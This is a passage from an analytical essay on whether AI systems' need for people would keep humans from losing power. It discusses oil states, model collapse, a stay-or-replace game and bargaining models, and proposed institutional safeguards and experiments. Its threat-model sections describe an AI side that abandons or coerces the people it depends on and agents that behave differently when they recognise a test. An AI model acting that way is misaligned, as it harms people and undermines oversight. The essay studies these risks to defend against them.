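Pensioners give this reply some support, since most no longer work yet have considerable political influence in many democracies. But they vote alongside workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. A society in which almost nobody's work was needed would be a much harder test. Someone also has to enforce election results. Today, soldiers and civil servants may refuse to obey an official who ignores one, but AI systems in those jobs might obey.

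States that live on oil revenue offer a closer comparison. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues that such states have less reason to look after their people because they do not depend on taxing their work. It predicts the same when governments earn most of their revenue from AI. It overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments provide many citizens with public jobs and subsidies but give them little say in who rules. These two countries are therefore better evidence that people can lose influence than that they will become poor.

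Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that the institutions a state already has matter. But most Norwegian adults work and pay tax, so Norway does not show what happens when a state hardly needs its people's work.

Another criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose their roles. If chip factories and research laboratories depend on skilled people and stable governments, a serious decline in either could slow AI progress and make people necessary again. Even then, people might not regain their influence, because they might have lost the skills and organisations they used to exert it. People could also lose influence without any decline in production, in which case nothing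 would interrupt AI progress.

People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and rules, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, so handing decisions to AI is not disempowerment in itself. Under the paper's definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence.

### Information that only people can supply

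Demirev's Informational Dependency Conjecture is that when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, their knowledge may degrade over time if they lose contact with outside sources of novelty they cannot generate themselves. Demirev argues that free human societies are the only known source of such novelty on a large enough scale. If so, an AI that planned far enough ahead would preserve human freedom in its own interest, without being instructed to.

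Research on "model collapse", the decline that can occur when AI models learn from text or images that earlier models produced, gives some basis for this concern. Suppose one in a hundred sentences that a model writes mentions a rare disease. If the next model learns from only 100 of these sentences, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them mentions it. If that happens, the new model learns nothing about the disease, and neither will its successors unless the information comes from outside. Experiments with language models and simpler systems have found this kind of loss, with rare content disappearing first.

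However, outside information does not have to come from people. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) derives two ways a model can deteriorate, by losing variety and by drifting randomly away from the truth. Both results apply only to a closed loop with no lasting outside signal. A thermometer, a telescope or a laboratory robot could supply such a signal.

Demirev's conjecture therefore holds only if people provide something that instruments cannot. The most plausible example is information about people themselves, such as what they want. An assistant in an assistance game needs this information, although it needs less as it learns. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with people might not need it at all.

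The amount of outside information also matters. Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* reports that researchers at King's College London prevented collapse in simplified models by adding a single real data point from outside, even when the models had vastly more machine-made data. The researchers have yet to test larger systems. If the result held in those systems, it would help developers but weaken the case for mutual dependence, because an AI might need only a handful of people. It might even need only old human writing, since developers can reduce collapse by keeping the original human data and adding generated data to it.

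The stay-or-replace model can show what would follow if Demirev were right. Suppose K is 20, and A starts at 70 but falls by 5% each period after the AI side leaves. The values are now

| Discount factor | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9 | 500 | 463 |
| d = 0.7 | 167 | 189 |

The patient AI side stays because it gives enough weight to the later losses, while the impatient one takes the early gains and leaves. Demirev's argument therefore requires a long planning horizon, which alignment research would have to provide. If the AI side finds another source of novelty, so that A no longer falls, the patient one leaves too. Demirev calls this the "Substrate Replacement Risk" and treats it as the main case in which the argument fails.

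Demirev describes the claim as a conjecture to test and as an addition to alignment work. It has one advantage over the preservation argument. If human societies are valuable because they are unpredictable, an AI has a reason to leave people free as well as alive. But that reason may apply to only some people, since a small population might supply enough novelty.

### Keeping people necessary on purpose

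If people are likely to become less useful, a designer could build AI systems that cannot work without them. In Peace Treaty Architecture, a minor proposal from posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI would forget everything at the end of each session, and a person would keep the records needed to continue the work. Robot bodies would be separate tools that the AI could use but not inhabit. The posts compare this arrangement to the Cold War, when neither superpower could safely attack the other.

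The evidence for the proposal comes from an informal project that used one AI model and took no measurements. The proposal's main weakness is that someone else could let an AI save its own notes. This would take very little effort and make the AI more convenient, so K in the model would be close to zero.

Competition makes any artificial dependence hard to maintain, especially if the economic loss grows over time. If a rule requiring human approval lowers a country's output by a constant 2%, the country stays 2% behind an otherwise identical rival. If the rule instead cuts annual growth from 5% to 3%, the country's output after 30 years is only about 56% of the rival's. Few governments would accept the second loss, particularly if output affects military strength. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that when governments see AI as a source of national power, critics can portray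 any slowdown to protect human abilities as weakness.

It also helps answer the objection about cost. Institutions need people who can understand, repair and improve the systems they rely on, so keeping those abilities can be worth the money for more than covering AI outages. A compulsory signature that nobody takes seriously has no such benefit, and competitors would be right to drop it.

Rules that bind every competitor can also help. Aviation authorities generally require two pilots on large passenger flights, so an airline cannot undercut its rivals by flying with one. A government can make similar rules for companies in its own country, but rules between countries would require an agreement and a way to check compliance.

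### The cost of needing AI

All three arguments rest on AI, or the institutions that use it, needing people, but none requires people to need AI. If people also depend on AI, whoever controls the AI gains leverage over them.

In a standard model of bargaining, each side receives what it could get alone plus half of the gain from cooperating. Suppose that people and the AI side produce 100 together. Alone, the AI side could get 45 after the cost of replacing people, and people could produce 20. Cooperation therefore gains 35, so the AI side receives 62.5 and people receive 37.5. If people lose skill and could produce only 5 alone, their share falls to 30, even though joint output is still 100.

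The loss of skill described in the previous section would therefore weaken people's bargaining position even if the AI were always available. A company or government may hold the leverage instead of the AI. For example, a hospital that cannot check prescriptions without one supplier's system may have to accept a higher price, while the supplier can do without one of its thousand hospitals.

A defender of mutual dependence could reply that people already rely on power companies and banks without being at their mercy. This is largely because governments regulate these services and people often have alternatives. Regulation and alternatives could also limit the power of AI suppliers, but they would do so by making people less dependent on any particular AI. They are therefore a reason to aim for unequal dependence, in which AI depends on people more than people depend on AI.

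### Being needed and being treated well

A system can depend on people and still treat them badly. Plantation owners depended on enslaved people's work, which gave them a reason to hold those people by force. Commenters on Grace's post made a similar point about honeybees. Beekeepers need their bees but take their honey, replace it with cheap syrup, and kill queens that do not suit them.

The stay-or-replace model left out coercion. In the case where A is 55, the AI side receives 50 by cooperating and 45 by replacing people. Suppose it could instead force people to work. If forced work produces 90, and feeding and guarding the workers uses up 25, the AI side keeps 65. It would still need people, but it would do better by coercing them than by cooperating.

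People are safer if they can refuse to work and their refusal does damage. The participation argument partly covers this because it includes consent as well as work. Consent matters most for work that is hard to force, such as research or caring for patients, where a supervisor cannot easily tell whether someone is doing their best. AI could weaken this protection too, by making it cheaper to monitor people.

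Refusal also usually has to be collective. A country may depend on its nurses, but a hospital can replace any one of them. A strike works only if enough nurses can organise and afford to stop working.

### What institutions could do

Governments could protect people's income and influence in ways that don't depend on people being useful. One way is to tax AI and give people a legal right to part of the revenue. *Position* proposes a "token tax" on the units of text that AI models process, and recommends passing it before governments lose their reasons to act. Acting early makes sense because people can demand such laws more effectively while the state still needs their work. But the tax would make the state more dependent on AI revenue, just as oil states depend on oil. Paying part of the revenue directly to citizens, under a law that is hard to repeal, would reduce this problem but not remove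 it.

Institutions that use AI could take other steps:

- Keep the power to change an AI's goals, overturn its decisions and switch to another system, and give named people the time and information to use that power.
- Practise working without the AI, so that switching it off remains a realistic option.
- Use more than one supplier, and keep records in a form that another system can read.
- Let the people affected by decisions challenge them before someone who can change the result.

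An institution should test these powers because they can disappear even if the rules stay the same. A ministry could check how long it can run essential services without AI, or how often officials overturn an AI's decision and see the change take effect. A government could also track how much of its revenue comes from people's work, since a fall would be an early sign that the government needs its citizens less.

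### Missing evidence

The preservation argument has no direct evidence, because no AI has yet been able to choose between keeping and replacing the people it depends on. Researchers could study a small version of this choice by giving AI agents a long task that requires a partner, gradually making the partner easier to replace, and recording when the agents stop cooperating. The results would be only a rough guide, because the agents might behave differently if they recognised the test or were copying stories from their training data.

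Researchers could test the participation argument by comparing public agencies that automated at different times and checking whether they became slower to respond to complaints. They would have to separate the effect of needing fewer staff from the effects of new software and budget cuts. Even a clear result would apply only to agencies within a state that still needed its citizens.

The information argument is the easiest to test. Demirev calls for experiments with current frontier models. Researchers could train several generations of a model on the output of earlier generations, adding new human writing in some runs, the same amount of data from scientific instruments in others, and nothing in the rest. If the instrument data prevented decline as well as the human writing did, there would be no reason for the conjecture to single out people. If human writing worked better, researchers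 would still need to find out whether it had to be new, because an AI that could learn just as well from old writing would not need living people to produce more.
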